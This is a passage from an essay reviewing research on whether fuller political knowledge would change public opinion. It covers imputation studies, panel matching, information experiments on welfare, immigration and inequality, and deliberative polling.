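The informed share in his data rose from 11 per cent in 2004 to 47 per cent in 2016. The effect would therefore have fallen from $0.89m$ to $0.53m$, a drop of 40 per cent, even if knowledge mattered as much to each person as before. (The informed share rose from 13 to 35 per cent between 2008 and 2012 alone. So large a jump in four years may owe more to how the surveys asked or scored the questions than to real learning.)

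Low-knowledge voters can also change sides quickly. *Just enough information voters* (2026), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, argues that many of the voters who decided the 2024 election for Donald Trump follow politics very little. It quotes a January 2026 poll in which his support among low-knowledge voters had fallen to 43 per cent. Well over 55 per cent of all 2024 voters disapproved of him, so low-knowledge voters no longer stood out much as his supporters. The poll doesn't control for age, education or anything else, so it doesn't measure an information effect. But it suggests that imputing informed opinions might have shown that ignorance helped Trump in 2024 and made little difference fourteen months later.

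### Which directions recur

| Study | What it covers | Typical shift | Who or what gains from full information | Changed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Althaus | 45 US policy questions, 1988 and 1992 | About 7 points | Depends on the issue | 9 of 45 |
| Bartels | 6 US presidential elections, 1972–1992 | 2 points by party, 5 by incumbency | Republicans and challengers | None |
| Blais and colleagues | 6 Canadian elections | 2.3 points | The Liberals' rivals, in three elections | Probably 1 |
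| Oscarsson | 6 Swedish elections, 1985–2002 | 2.7 points | Parties of the right | Probably 2 |
| Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen | UK referendum, 2016 | 9.7 to 10.6 points | Remain | Yes |
| Ahlstrom-Vij | US presidential preference, 2004–2016 | 0.1 to 2.5 points | Republicans, slightly, in three of four years | Not estimated |

Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen conclude that better-informed voters do not consistently prefer any party or ideology. This seems right for parties, but two narrower patterns might still hold across countries.

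One possible explanation is that ignorance helps whoever is in power. Bartels found this for American presidents. The Canadian Liberals governed from 1993 to 2006, which covers much of the period that Blais and colleagues studied. In Sweden, the Social Democrats were in government going into five of Oscarsson's six elections, so a gain for the right was usually a gain for the opposition. Voters who know little may choose the name they recognise. But the later American figures count against this explanation. Sitting presidents stood in 2004 and 2012, and full information would have helped one by 0.2 points and hurt the other by 0.5, both much smaller effects than the 5 points that Bartels found.

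The other possible pattern is a move towards the economic right. The informed public wanted less government in Althaus's surveys and trusted markets more in Caplan's, while Swedish parties of the right and Danish Conservatives gained votes. Coincidence is less likely because these results come from different countries and different measures of knowledge. But Althaus's informed public was also far more willing to pay taxes to cut the deficit, and a vote for a Swedish party of the right is not a vote for small government by American standards. The evidence supports a modest rightward tendency on some economic questions in rich democracies, but using it to predict the direction on a new question would be risky.

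The effect of information on support for gay adoption looks more specific to its time. In 1992, full information raised support by an estimated 12 points. By 2016 the effect had shrunk, and Americans had become much more accepting of gay couples. The best-informed people may have heard the arguments before the rest of the public did. If so, the 1992 estimate was an early sign of where opinion was going, but an observer in 1992 could not have known whether the gap would last.

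## Do these calculations measure the effect of knowledge or of something else?

Imputation compares different people rather than tracking the same people as they learn, so its estimates measure the effect of knowledge only if people with the same recorded characteristics but different quiz scores are otherwise alike.

In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 people on low incomes grew up in poor homes and 200 in comfortable ones. In the first group 70 per cent favour higher welfare spending, and in the second 40 per cent. Knowledge doesn't affect anyone's view, but people from comfortable homes heard more about politics as children and know more about it now.

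| Upbringing | People | In favour | Well informed | In favour among the well informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 800 | 560 | 80 | 56 |
| Comfortable | 200 | 80 | 120 | 48 |
| All | 1,000 | 640 (64%) | 200 | 104 (52%) |

A model that includes income but not upbringing would estimate informed support at 52 per cent, an information effect of 12 points, even though the true effect is zero.

Althaus does not control for upbringing, interest in politics, intelligence or personality. One reply is that his many controls, which include education, occupation and religion, capture much of the influence of these omitted factors. This is probably true of upbringing, since you can tell a good deal about a person's parents from her education. It is less convincing for interest in politics. Adding interest to the model would not solve the problem, because interest leads people to learn about politics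 but can also grow as they learn. Controlling for it would then remove part of the effect of knowledge along with the confounding.

Jasjeet Sekhon's *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies* finds the same dilemma in Bartels's study of presidential elections. Bartels left out party and ideology because knowledge might have shaped them. But his model then predicted many votes badly, and he had to assume that informed and uninformed voters with the same demographics were interchangeable. When Sekhon refitted the model with a technique that gives less weight to the badly predicted votes, the information effects disappeared. They also disappeared when he kept the ordinary technique and added party, ideology and interactions. He doesn't present either version as the right one, and argues that a survey taken at one time can't show which characteristics came before the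 knowledge and which came from it.

### Opinions that lead to learning

Caplan, who likes the method, warned about reverse causation in a 2008 post on Econlib, an economics site. People who know a lot about reptiles buy more of them, but probably because they learned about reptiles after coming to like them. Caplan thinks this is less of a problem in politics, since few people study international trade for fun. His best counter-example is that people who follow politics closely might support public broadcasting because it shows programmes they enjoy.

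Trade is a convenient example for Caplan, since plenty of people start following politics because they feel strongly about other issues, such as guns or abortion. But those feelings would distort an imputed opinion only if one side's supporters learned more than the other's. If both sides of the abortion debate learned the same amount, informed people would divide as everyone else does. Caring about an issue may also do less for learning than one might expect. Joshua Robison, a political scientist at Leiden University, used a panel study, which interviews the same people more than once, and found little sign that people who rated an issue as important knew or learned more about the candidates. This gives Caplan only modest support, because people may learn about policies differently from how they learn about candidates.

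Caplan also warns about extending the method from voters to consumers. He suspects that people who knew more about financial markets would buy more index funds. But some consumers would not change their purchases however much they learned, and others would change in the opposite direction. The error term, the part of behaviour that the model leaves unexplained, may consist largely of individual tastes. Caplan thinks this matters less in politics, where everyone lives under one policy and only the distribution of opinion counts. It matters a great deal to anyone who uses an imputed opinion on behalf of a particular person.

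### What a quiz score stands for

Knowing the vice president's name cannot by itself change anyone's view of welfare, so a causal interpretation of the estimates depends on the other knowledge that a high score indicates. Ahlstrom-Vij reports that Althaus takes being informed to include certain ways of thinking and a large stock of political information that affects how a person handles new facts. On this definition, some of what critics would call confounding is part of being informed. That makes the estimates easier to defend, but a worse guide to what a briefing paper would do, because this knowledge and these ways of thinking take a long time to acquire.

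These calculations may also measure the effect of party loyalty. The political scientist John Zaller found that informed people are best at recognising which political messages fit their existing outlook and rejecting the others. An informed person's opinion may therefore be the one her party recommends. *Policy Polarization among Party Elites and the Significance of Political Awareness* examined American opinions on abortion, race and welfare as the parties' leaders moved apart over several decades, and found that only the well informed responded.

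Ahlstrom-Vij replies that following a party can be a sensible division of labour, in which citizens rely on specialists who share their basic values. He notes that Zaller himself rejected the idea that elites lead people into opinions they would drop if they had the best available information. *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (Bullock, 2011) offers some support. In its two experiments, when people had information about a policy, it affected their attitudes at least as much as their party leaders' positions did.

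The philosopher Michael Hannon, whose objection Ahlstrom-Vij discusses, argues that partisanship may cause people both to learn about politics and to engage in motivated reasoning (handling evidence in ways that protect the views they already hold). If so, high scorers' opinions partly reflect the loyalty that made them learn, and giving the same knowledge to someone without that loyalty might not produce the same opinions. Motivated reasoning can also stop people from acquiring knowledge. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen concede that a person might refuse to believe a fact when told it, even if knowing it would change her mind. They therefore do not present their estimates as a way to change attitudes.

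### Guesses and noisy scores

Lucky guesses can also make people seem more knowledgeable than they are. On a quiz with six true-or-false questions, someone who knows three answers and guesses the rest gets a perfect score one time in eight. Ahlstrom-Vij fitted a scoring model that allows for lucky guesses to the survey he used for the Brexit referendum, and found very few. He also dropped two of the survey's six questions because they were so easy that they didn't separate informed people from the rest.

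Random error in the scores tends to make the method understate the effect of knowledge. Jerzak and Jessee (2025), in *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors*, work out by how much in the simplest case, a linear regression with knowledge as the only predictor. Let true knowledge have a variance of 1, let the random error in the quiz have a variance of $\sigma^2$, and rescale the quiz scores so that they also have a variance of 1, as researchers usually do. The estimated effect is then

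$$\hat\beta=\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}$$

where $\beta$ is the true effect. The reliability of a quiz is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences in knowledge, which here is $1/(1+\sigma^2)$. Sekhon puts the reliability of most knowledge scales in the American election surveys at about 0.8 to 0.85. At 0.8, the estimate is 89 per cent of the true effect.

Measurement error shrinks the estimated effect of knowledge more when the model also includes characteristics that go with knowledge, such as education, because their coefficients absorb part of its effect. In Jerzak and Jessee's applications, correcting for error raised some estimates by as much as 50 per cent and hardly changed others. Althaus used a logit model rather than a linear regression, so these figures are only a rough guide to his results. But they show that better measurement could make information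 effects larger, while better controls might make them smaller.

The choice of knowledge questions may matter less for votes than for policy opinions. Sekhon got similar results for votes from five measures of knowledge, ranging from interviewers' impressions to people's ability to place the candidates on policy issues. *Identification in discrete choice models with imperfect information* (2019) presents a method for estimating fully informed vote shares without any measure of what voters know. For policy opinions, however, Gilens found that general quizzes miss facts that bear on particular policies.

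### Following people as they learn

Panel studies can get closer to cause and effect because they show who learned something between interviews and whether those people then changed their minds. In *Rethinking the Role of Political Information* (2011), Matthew Levendusky argued that nearly all the evidence for large information effects came from surveys taken at one time, and that such surveys systematically overstate the effects. When he re-estimated them with several techniques designed to reduce this bias, they often fell to between a quarter and a half of their former size. He concluded that the effects are "much smaller than previous estimates suggest" (quoted in the blog post *What People Know isn't as Important as We Thought*, 2011).

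If Althaus's results shrank by the same proportion, his average collective shift would fall from 6.5 points to between 1.6 and 3.3, and his average individual shift from 12.8 points to between 3.2 and 6.4. Support for paying more tax to cut the deficit would rise from 31 per cent to between 36 and 42 per cent, rather than to 53, and so would remain a minority view. This is only an illustration, because Levendusky's article dealt largely with political behaviour such as voting and participation, and the effects on policy opinions might shrink by more or less.

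Sekhon's own study shows how such a test works. He used American panel surveys from 1972–76, 1980 and 1992–96, and proceeded roughly as follows:

1. Record everything the first interview reveals about each person, including party, ideology and voting intention.
2. Find the people whose level of political information changed by a later interview.
3. Match each of them with someone whose level did not change but who gave similar answers at the first interview. The matches had to agree exactly on party and previous vote, and as closely as possible on everything else, which in most of the surveys meant several hundred variables.
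4. Compare how often the two groups changed their vote.

People whose information level changed between January and June 1980 were 11 points more likely than the people they were matched with to have changed their voting intention by September. In the 1990s panel, where the changes took place over years, the difference was 34 points. By election day, the difference had disappeared in every panel.

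The 1980 campaign suggests why. In January, 60 per cent of respondents could say where Ronald Reagan stood on defence spending, and by September 80 per cent could. People who learned to place him on all five issues in the survey moved towards him first. Those who had learned less moved later, and by November the two groups voted alike. Sekhon concludes that the campaign gave inattentive voters the cues they needed. In Mexico's 2000 presidential election the differences lasted until election day, which he attributes to the weaker parties, interest groups and other sources of cues in a new democracy.

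These results are good evidence that shortcuts can work for votes in an established democracy. They are weaker evidence about policy opinions, because no campaign spends ten months telling people which side of each policy question suits them. The November estimates are also imprecise. Sekhon says their standard errors are larger than the estimates, so he could have missed a moderate effect.

Matching can also remove part of the effect of knowledge. Someone who has read about politics for thirty years may have formed her party loyalty and ideology because of what she read. Matching on party and ideology at the first interview removes that influence and leaves only the effect of what she learned afterwards. Panel studies therefore measure the effect of recent learning, while Althaus wanted to estimate the effect of a lifetime of learning. The true long-run effect probably lies between the two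 kinds of estimate, though it could fall outside them.

Sekhon adds that his method can estimate how one voter would have voted if she had learned more, but not what would happen if everyone were well informed. In that case candidates, journalists and activists would behave differently, and the voter's neighbours would influence her in new ways. He knows of no way to answer this larger question with data. Imputation estimates the outcome by adding up individual voters' predicted choices and assuming that everything else stays the same.

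### An unwelcome result

The political scientist Robert Erikson criticised Althaus's book in the journal *Critical Review*. Caplan picked out one of his several reasons for doubt in Econlib's *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ*. Erikson observes that Althaus's informed public wants less government and is less inclined to redistribute income, and that the shift on redistribution is largest among the poor, which would bring the views of rich and poor closer together. "This is far from the vision of liberal reformers," Erikson writes.

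Caplan reads this as an appeal to political scientists' left-wing sympathies. He thinks Erikson expects his colleagues to find the result so absurd that they will reject the method that produced it, though Caplan can't tell whether Erikson himself sees it that way.

If that was the argument, Caplan is right to dismiss it, because disliking a method's conclusions doesn't make the method wrong. But the result is still suspicious, because the few poor people who score well may have had more comfortable childhoods than other poor people, or may mix with richer people, which would make their opinions more like richer people's. The method would then show the poor moving furthest to the right and class divisions shrinking, even if knowledge had no effect. It would show the same if learning more really did change poor people's minds. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations.

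### Modelled democracy

Which explanation is right matters much more if the results decide elections. Ahlstrom-Vij's proposal, which he calls modelled democracy, would replace the ballot with a long face-to-face interview like those in academic election surveys. Each voter would state her preferences, describe her circumstances and take a knowledge quiz. A statistical model would then estimate how each would have voted if fully informed, and the estimated totals would decide the election. Since researchers disagree about what to hold constant, he suggests averaging the results of several reasonable models. He would not use the method in an electorate of fewer than about 1,000 people.

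The proposal belongs to an old tradition that includes John Stuart Mill, who wanted extra votes for the educated, and the philosopher Jason Brennan, who would restrict the vote to people who can show that they are competent. The philosopher David Estlund objects to Mill's plan because educated people are more likely to be rich or white and may share biases as a result, so a reasonable citizen could refuse to be ruled by them. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks his system avoids this objection because everyone still takes part. He and Allen even call the method more egalitarian than counting stated preferences, which favours privileged people because they know more about politics.

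Ahlstrom-Vij also needs to show that an imputed vote is the voter's own. Suppose a woman supports a policy of lower immigration only because she thinks immigration damages the economy, and later learns that it doesn't. She will regret her choice in a way she would not regret a stranger's identical mistake. His explanation is that she acted against what she had wanted all along, so her real preference was the informed one. This is persuasive in her case because she learned the fact and changed her mind. But a model shows only that better-informed people who resemble her in certain respects hold a different view. If they hold it because of their upbringing, she could learn everything they know without changing her mind or regretting her choice.

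Poorer groups are the most exposed to this risk, since few of their members are well informed. The method described in Ahlstrom-Vij's guide, *Modeling information effects in R with the informationeffects package*, gives each informed person a weight equal to one divided by the probability that someone of that age, sex, education and income is informed. The coefficients in the guide's British example put that probability at about 3 per cent for a woman aged 26 to 35 with no qualifications and an income in the lowest fifth, and about 94 per cent for a man over 65 with a postgraduate degree and an income in the highest fifth. One such informed woman counts as much as 31 such informed men. If she is unlike other women in her position, the weighting multiplies the error. Ahlstrom-Vij cautions in the guide that extreme scores have a disproportionate influence.

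A simpler model avoids relying on a few unusual people by using data from everyone else to estimate how knowledge affects their group. Ahlstrom-Vij's first referendum model estimated 67 quantities from 1,467 people. It had no interactions, so it assumed that knowledge shifted the log-odds by the same amount for poor and rich voters. With a survey of this size, researchers must either assume that knowledge affects all groups alike or trust a handful of unusual people to represent the rest of their group.

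Estlund raised this worry in general form against models that use education as a stand-in for knowledge, saying that other factors might "travel with higher education" and outweigh its benefits. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that if critics can name the missing factor, researchers can improve the model by adding it. If critics can say only that some factor might be missing, he argues, they are demanding certainty, a standard that no existing electoral system could meet either, given low turnout, gerrymandering and technical failures.

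The first half of this answer is too optimistic, because interest in politics and party loyalty are easy to name but hard to add to the model without removing some of the effect it is meant to measure. The second half is a good reply to critics who have only a suspicion, but critics now have evidence. Levendusky's estimates shrank when he improved the comparison, and the effects disappeared in Sekhon's replication of Bartels. An ordinary election can also misstate the popular will, but officials can at least show a voter who complains about the result that they counted the vote she cast.

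Althaus, whose method Ahlstrom-Vij adapted, makes a smaller claim for it and declines to call his simulated opinions people's true interests.

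## What happens when people are told a specific fact?

In an information experiment, researchers randomly choose who is told a fact and who isn't. The two groups should therefore be alike in upbringing, party loyalty and interest in politics, the characteristics that make imputed opinions hard to interpret. If their opinions then differ by more than sampling error, being told the fact caused the difference. Being told a fact isn't quite the same as knowing it, because some people won't listen and others won't believe it.

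Gilens studied policy-specific facts using ordinary surveys and experiments in which people were told a fact. Even among the Americans with the most general knowledge, only 28 per cent knew that crime had fallen. Telling people about the fall lowered support for more prison spending by an estimated 18.9 percentage points among those with full general knowledge. In the same group, telling people how little of the federal budget goes to foreign aid lowered support for cutting aid by 16.6 points. By comparison, only three of the 45 shifts that Althaus calculated were larger than 15 points.

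These numbers are for people with the most general knowledge, the group in which Gilens found that specific facts had the greatest effect. He suggests that such people are better at using a new fact to make a political judgement. Both estimates have large standard errors, so the true effects could be much smaller. Because people heard the fact and gave their opinions in the same interview, the experiments could not show whether the effects lasted.

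The prison result is still a problem for imputation, because imputing opinions from general knowledge moves them in the opposite direction from a plainly relevant fact. People with more general knowledge were more likely to support prison spending, but learning the crime trend made people less likely to support it. A model that raised everyone's quiz score to the maximum would have predicted more support for prison spending, based on the answers of high scorers who mostly did not know the trend. High scorers may know other things that count in favour of prisons, so a fully informed public might still want them.

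### Welfare, immigration and inequality

Other experiments found much smaller effects. For *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship* (2000), Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues interviewed 1,160 Illinois residents by telephone about welfare. Interviewers told about 300 of them six facts chosen with the help of welfare experts, including the average yearly payment to a family and welfare's share of the federal budget. They gave about 300 others a multiple-choice quiz on the same facts, and gave a control group neither.

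In the quiz, 90 per cent of people got the budget share wrong, and only 3 per cent got more than half of the six facts right. Most errors made welfare look worse than it was, and people who were far off were often more confident than people who were right. Of those who correctly put the share of families on welfare at 7 per cent, 47 per cent felt fairly or very confident, compared with 74 per cent of those who put it at 25 per cent. Yet people who heard the correct facts were no more favourable to welfare than the control group. Kuklinski and colleagues did not ask them afterwards what they believed, so these people may have ignored the facts, or accepted them and kept their opinions.

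*The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2016) describes four survey experiments, and the published article covers seven, conducted over 11 years. Most told people that about 12 in every 100 US residents were born abroad. Sides reports on Good Authority, a political science site, that estimates of the number fell by 6 points among people who saw the figure, and by 11 points among those who gave their own estimate first and were then explicitly corrected. People learned the fact, but their views on immigration did not consistently change.

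The individual results show why one experiment can mislead. Hopkins and colleagues measured support for restricting immigration on a scale from 1 to 5. In 2006, people who received a correction averaged 3.74, against 3.51 for people who only guessed. In 2008, people who read the correct figure averaged 3.53, against 3.83 for guessers. Alone, the first result might have suggested that corrections cause a backlash, and the second that information makes people more welcoming. Hopkins and colleagues then tested both versions in two parallel surveys in 2010, with a total of 1,863 people. In the combined data, people who read the figure were 0.10 points more restrictive than guessers, with a standard error of 0.07. This is consistent with a small increase in support for restriction, but with hardly any decrease. Telling people the immigrant share of their own postal district made no clear difference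 either.

In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues tried much harder to change minds. They recruited about 4,000 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and gave half of them an interactive presentation on inequality. It showed people where they stood in the income distribution and what they would have earned if everyone had shared equally in economic growth since 1980. It also included a graph in which growth was faster in periods of high top tax rates, and a slide explaining that only the largest 0.1 per cent of estates pay the estate tax, a tax on what people leave when they die. Kuziemko and colleagues chose material they expected to increase support for redistribution, so the presentation was closer to the best case for redistribution than to a balanced briefing.

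| Opinion | Control group | Effect of the presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality is a very serious problem | 29% | +10 points |
| Inequality has increased | 74% | +12 points |
| Raise income tax on millionaires | 74% | +5 points |
| Raise the minimum wage | 69% | +3 points |
| Raise the estate tax | 17% | +36 points |

The presentation made people more concerned about inequality but hardly changed what they wanted the government to do, except on the estate tax. The average tax rate they preferred for the richest 1 per cent rose by less than 1 percentage point, from about 30 per cent. In the group that saw the presentation, 20 per cent dropped out, compared with 9 per cent of the control group, though those who finished were similar in the two groups.

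Opinions of politicians can be just as hard to change. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood tested journalists' fact-checks of claims Donald Trump made during the 2016 campaign, including one about rising crime. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, even among his supporters, but didn't measurably change people's opinions of him. This is weaker evidence about policy views, since a voter can have many reasons for backing a candidate who gets a statistic wrong.

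### Facts about what immigrants are like

Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal (2020), in *Does Information Change Attitudes Toward Immigrants?*, suspected that earlier immigration studies had used the wrong fact, because people may care less about how many immigrants there are than about whether immigrants work, commit crimes and speak English. In two online experiments, with 1,193 and 802 Americans, the researchers asked participants to estimate five numbers: the shares of the population who were immigrants and undocumented immigrants, and the percentages of immigrants who were unemployed, in prison and unable to speak English. The average guess was too high for all five. Half of the participants then saw the correct figures beside their own guesses.

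The results are in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around their average. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations would raise support for a policy from 50 to about 54 per cent.

Beliefs closely tied to the five figures became more favourable to immigrants by 0.28 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.37 in the other. Broader views, such as whether immigrants had brought the country more advantages than disadvantages, improved by about 0.12 in both. Policy preferences moved by only 0.05 and 0.06, less than a fifth as much as the beliefs tied to the figures, and these shifts could be due to chance.

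The effect on policy preferences differed by party. In Grigorieff and colleagues' combined data from the two experiments, the information made Republicans' policy preferences more favourable to immigration by about 0.16 standard deviations, equivalent to a rise from 50 to 56 per cent, while Democrats' barely changed. Democrats were more favourable to begin with and had less room to change. Four weeks later, people in the second experiment still remembered the figures fairly well. The effect on their beliefs had weakened, but the effect on their policy preferences was no smaller.

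That persistence eases a common worry about these studies, which *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, by Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, calls "experimenter demand effects": participants may work out what the researchers hope to find and give it to them. They are less likely to be doing this a month later. The effects on behaviour were mixed. In the second experiment, people who saw the figures offered a pro-immigration charity 36 per cent more money, but the first experiment found no clear effect on donations, and neither found that more people signed a petition for more green cards.

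Grigorieff and colleagues also analysed large surveys from the United States and 12 other countries in which some people were told only the immigrant share of the population. Those people became less likely to say that there were too many immigrants, but no more likely to support admitting refugees or legalising undocumented immigrants. Grigorieff and colleagues count "too many" as a belief about numbers, but it is also partly an opinion. The information therefore changed one judgement, but not support for the policies that might seem to follow from it.

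### The typical size of the effect

The most recent papers report that facts usually change beliefs. Nyhan, Stainfield and Weaver (2024), in *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation*, note that corrections have reduced misperceptions about subjects such as climate change and public health. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) contrasts older research, which cast doubt on whether facts could change political attitudes, with newer studies in which people typically move toward the evidence.

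There is less evidence that correcting a belief changes the attitudes related to it. *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective* (2024) combined 67 statistical tests from 12 studies and found only weak evidence that people become less hostile to the other party when they learn what its members are really like. In new experiments with 2,846 people, changing Americans' beliefs about the other party had no consistent effect on hostility or support for political violence. These beliefs also shifted considerably over time without any correction, which suggests that they were too weakly held to be the cause of the hostility.

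The pattern Kuziemko and colleagues found seems to hold generally for economic policy. *Learning about inequality and demand for redistribution*, a meta-analysis published by the OECD, found that information about inequality had a sizeable effect on people's perceptions and concerns, but a rather small one on their demand for redistribution. Learning one's own place in the income distribution also had small effects. People who learned they were poorer than they had thought came to want more redistribution, and those who learned they were richer came to want less. If equal numbers make each mistake, correcting everyone could change many individual opinions without changing the average.

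Evidence that a policy works has a small but fairly reliable effect on public support for it. Reynolds, Stautz and colleagues reviewed experiments on policies in health, the environment and other fields. In 35 comparisons covering 30,858 people, telling people that a policy was effective raised support by 0.11 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.15). An effect of that size would raise support from 50 per cent to about 54 per cent.

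An experiment with 300 people in each group would miss an effect of that size about three times in four. Detecting it four times in five would take about 1,300 people in each group. The Illinois welfare survey had roughly 300 in each group, so its null result is good evidence against an effect as large as those Gilens estimated, but weak evidence against a typical one.

Researchers disagree about how meaningful average effects are. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, argues that readers should not take meta-analytic averages at face value, partly because they nearly always include badly designed studies. His example is research on correcting scientific misinformation. *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) defends the practice on the ground that "combining effects is the essence of meta-analysis", and that researchers must always decide which results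 belong together. Both have a point, because an average is useful for checking whether small effects are real but bad for predicting what a new fact will do. The effects on the last three policies in the table above average about 15 points, but none of the three is close to that figure.

### Why some facts change more minds

A second, smaller study by Kuklinski and colleagues suggests how a fact can affect people's views. They asked university students what percentage of the national budget went to welfare and what percentage should. A student who answered 22 and 5 would have a reason to want cuts, because her estimate is 17 points above her preferred level. If she then learned that the true figure was 1 per cent, she would no longer have that reason, since welfare spending would already be 4 points below the level she wanted.

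Let $b$ be the level a person believes to be true, $n$ the level she finds acceptable, and $w$ the weight that the gap between them has in her opinion. If $b'$ and $n'$ are the levels after she hears the fact, then as a simplification

$$\text{change in opinion}\approx w\,\big[(b'-n')-(b-n)\big]$$

The students behaved roughly in this way. Among the 32 who did not hear the correct figure, someone with a gap of 20 points would score about four points higher on a nine-point scale of support for cuts than someone with a gap of 1. Among the 34 who heard it straight after answering, the gap did not predict their opinions, and as a group they were more favourable to welfare spending. The sample is tiny. The budget share was one of the six facts that had made no visible difference in Illinois, but people there had heard it in a list, without first saying what the figure ought to be.

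According to the equation, a fact will do little if people already know it, because $b$ stays put. This may explain part of the contrast between the estate tax and the other policies in Kuziemko and colleagues' experiment. Three quarters of the control group already thought that inequality had increased, and as many already wanted higher taxes on millionaires. Few people knew how rarely anyone pays the estate tax. Kuziemko and colleagues found that respondents were "wildly misinformed" about it and think that this accounts for the large effect, which was almost unchanged a month later. (Presentation helped too. A version stripped of emotional content raised support by half instead of more than doubling it.)

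People with larger misperceptions don't necessarily respond more to a correction. Hopkins and colleagues grouped people by how much they had overestimated the immigrant population and found that those with the largest overestimates did not respond more. Grigorieff and colleagues found that people with larger errors seemed to respond more, but the difference was not statistically significant for most outcomes.

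People may also not believe the fact they are told. *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025) used charts to correct Americans' views of their political opponents and found small effects. Some participants doubted the data when it contradicted their predictions.

A fact's relevance to a person's reasons affects $w$. If a voter objects to immigration because they think immigrants take jobs or commit crimes, unemployment and prison figures address that objection far more directly than the number of immigrants does. Kuziemko and colleagues found something similar about welfare programmes. An emotional account of life at the poverty line made people more worried about poverty but barely changed their policy preferences. When the researchers also explained what the minimum wage and food stamps provide to such a family, people connected the problem to the policies, and support for the minimum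 wage and most of the anti-poverty programmes rose.

The political scientist Emily Thorson draws a related distinction in *The Invented State*, a book on false beliefs about current policy. Yglesias (2024), in *The misinformation that actually matters*, reports her finding that correcting people's predictions about a policy's effects does not change their attitudes in most studies, but telling them what the government already does often can. People who learn foreign aid's true share of the budget become less keen to cut it, as in Gilens's experiment, and people who learn what teachers earn seem to become less keen to raise their pay. Her finding about predictions is compatible with the small average effect that Reynolds and colleagues found, since many individual studies would have been too small to detect it.

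A fact can change people's answers to a survey question without changing the goal behind them. Someone who thinks teachers earn $45,000 and should earn $60,000 will say that their pay should rise. If she learns that they already earn $65,000, she may say that it should not, even though she still thinks $60,000 is right. When a question asks whether to increase or decrease something, the answer depends on what people think the present level is, so a fact about that level can have a large effect. This may be why the foreign-aid fact had such a large effect. It would also fit the very small change in answers to Kuziemko and colleagues' question about the ideal tax rate for the rich, which asked what the rate should be, not whether it should rise or fall.

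The opposite can also happen, when people revise $n$ to match their new belief. *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes* (2024) describes an experiment that gave Americans correct information about how many Mexican immigrants use welfare. The information had little effect on attitudes to immigration. The paper presents suggestive evidence that this was because some people lowered the level of welfare use they considered acceptable, so that the new figure was still too high. In a hypothetical case, a man thinks that 60 per cent of a group claim welfare and would accept 30. He then learns that the figure is 35 and decides that he would accept only 5, so the gap is still 30 points.

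The paper calls this motivated reasoning, and the invented case does look like an example of it. But people often have only a vague idea of what level is reasonable, and they can learn something about that from a true figure too. Grigorieff and colleagues found no sign of motivated reasoning, since Republicans and people worried about immigration changed their views more than others did. In a 2025 study of wage inequality by Hoy and colleagues, the most striking change was also among people who might have been expected to resist. Just over 20 per cent of those on the far right supported more spending on low-income households without the information, and almost half did with it, although most people's preferences stayed much the same. People can evidently reinterpret an unwelcome fact, but they don't always do so.

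Other beliefs, such as distrust of government, can also affect whether a fact changes people's views on policy. In Kuziemko and colleagues' main experiment, learning about inequality made people trust the government less, and only 16 per cent of the control group trusted it. In a follow-up, questions about lobbyists and the Wall Street bailout lowered trust further without changing how serious people thought poverty was. Support then fell for every anti-poverty policy except the minimum wage, which doesn't require the government to hand out money. A person can therefore accept that inequality has grown, dislike it, and reasonably oppose a new programme because she expects politicians to misuse the funds. We would need to know whether she is right about the politicians to work out what she would support if she were well informed.

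Some opinions may not rest on the disputed fact. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people dislike immigration for other reasons and then give a high estimate of the number of immigrants because it fits their view. In that case $w$ is zero, so the fact's true information effect is also zero, and a person who keeps her view after a correction has made no mistake. She may think, for example, that a country owes more to its existing residents than to newcomers, and census figures cannot settle that question. Someone else who keeps the same view by changing her standard after the correction may be protecting an opinion that depended on the error. An experiment that records only whether opinions changed will give the same result for both people.

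## How do opinions change in deliberative polls?

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to give ordinary citizens time to ask what a fact implies, hear people dispute it, and find out what else they need to know before they answer questions. People in an information experiment usually see a fact or two and answer minutes later, without a chance to do any of this.

### How a poll works

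Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Interview a random sample of the public about their opinions and their knowledge of the subject.
2. Invite them to take part in the event, which typically lasts a weekend.
3. Send those who accept a briefing document with the main arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory board of people with a stake in the issue typically checks it for balance and accuracy.
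4. Divide the participants at random into small groups. Trained moderators encourage quiet people, restrain talkative ones and make sure the main arguments on each side get a hearing.
5. Let the groups put questions to panels of experts and policymakers who disagree with one another.
6. Ask the original questions again at the end.

Many polls also survey a comparison group that does not deliberate. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the participants' average opinions before and after, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the comparison group's, the estimated effect of the event is

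$$(P_2-P_1)-(C_2-C_1)$$

The subtraction removes changes that would have happened anyway, for instance because of something in the news.

Participants don't have to agree on anything, and each fills in the final survey alone. Under the guidelines, moderators should not express opinions, add outside information or correct false statements (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026, *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*). So accurate information has to come from the briefing, the panels or other participants.

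The result of a deliberative poll is meant to represent what the whole public would think if everyone could consider the issue under what Fishkin calls "good conditions". It therefore estimates an informed preference, but besides gaining information, participants think harder about the issue and become more interested in it. This often starts weeks before the event, when they begin to follow the news and talk to their families about the issue.

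*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) discusses the political theorist Cristina Lafont's objection that if participants change their minds, many people outside the room will disagree with the result and not feel represented by it. Its answer is that the result represents what those people would think under the same conditions. This answers Lafont only if the participants resemble everyone else and the conditions are good.

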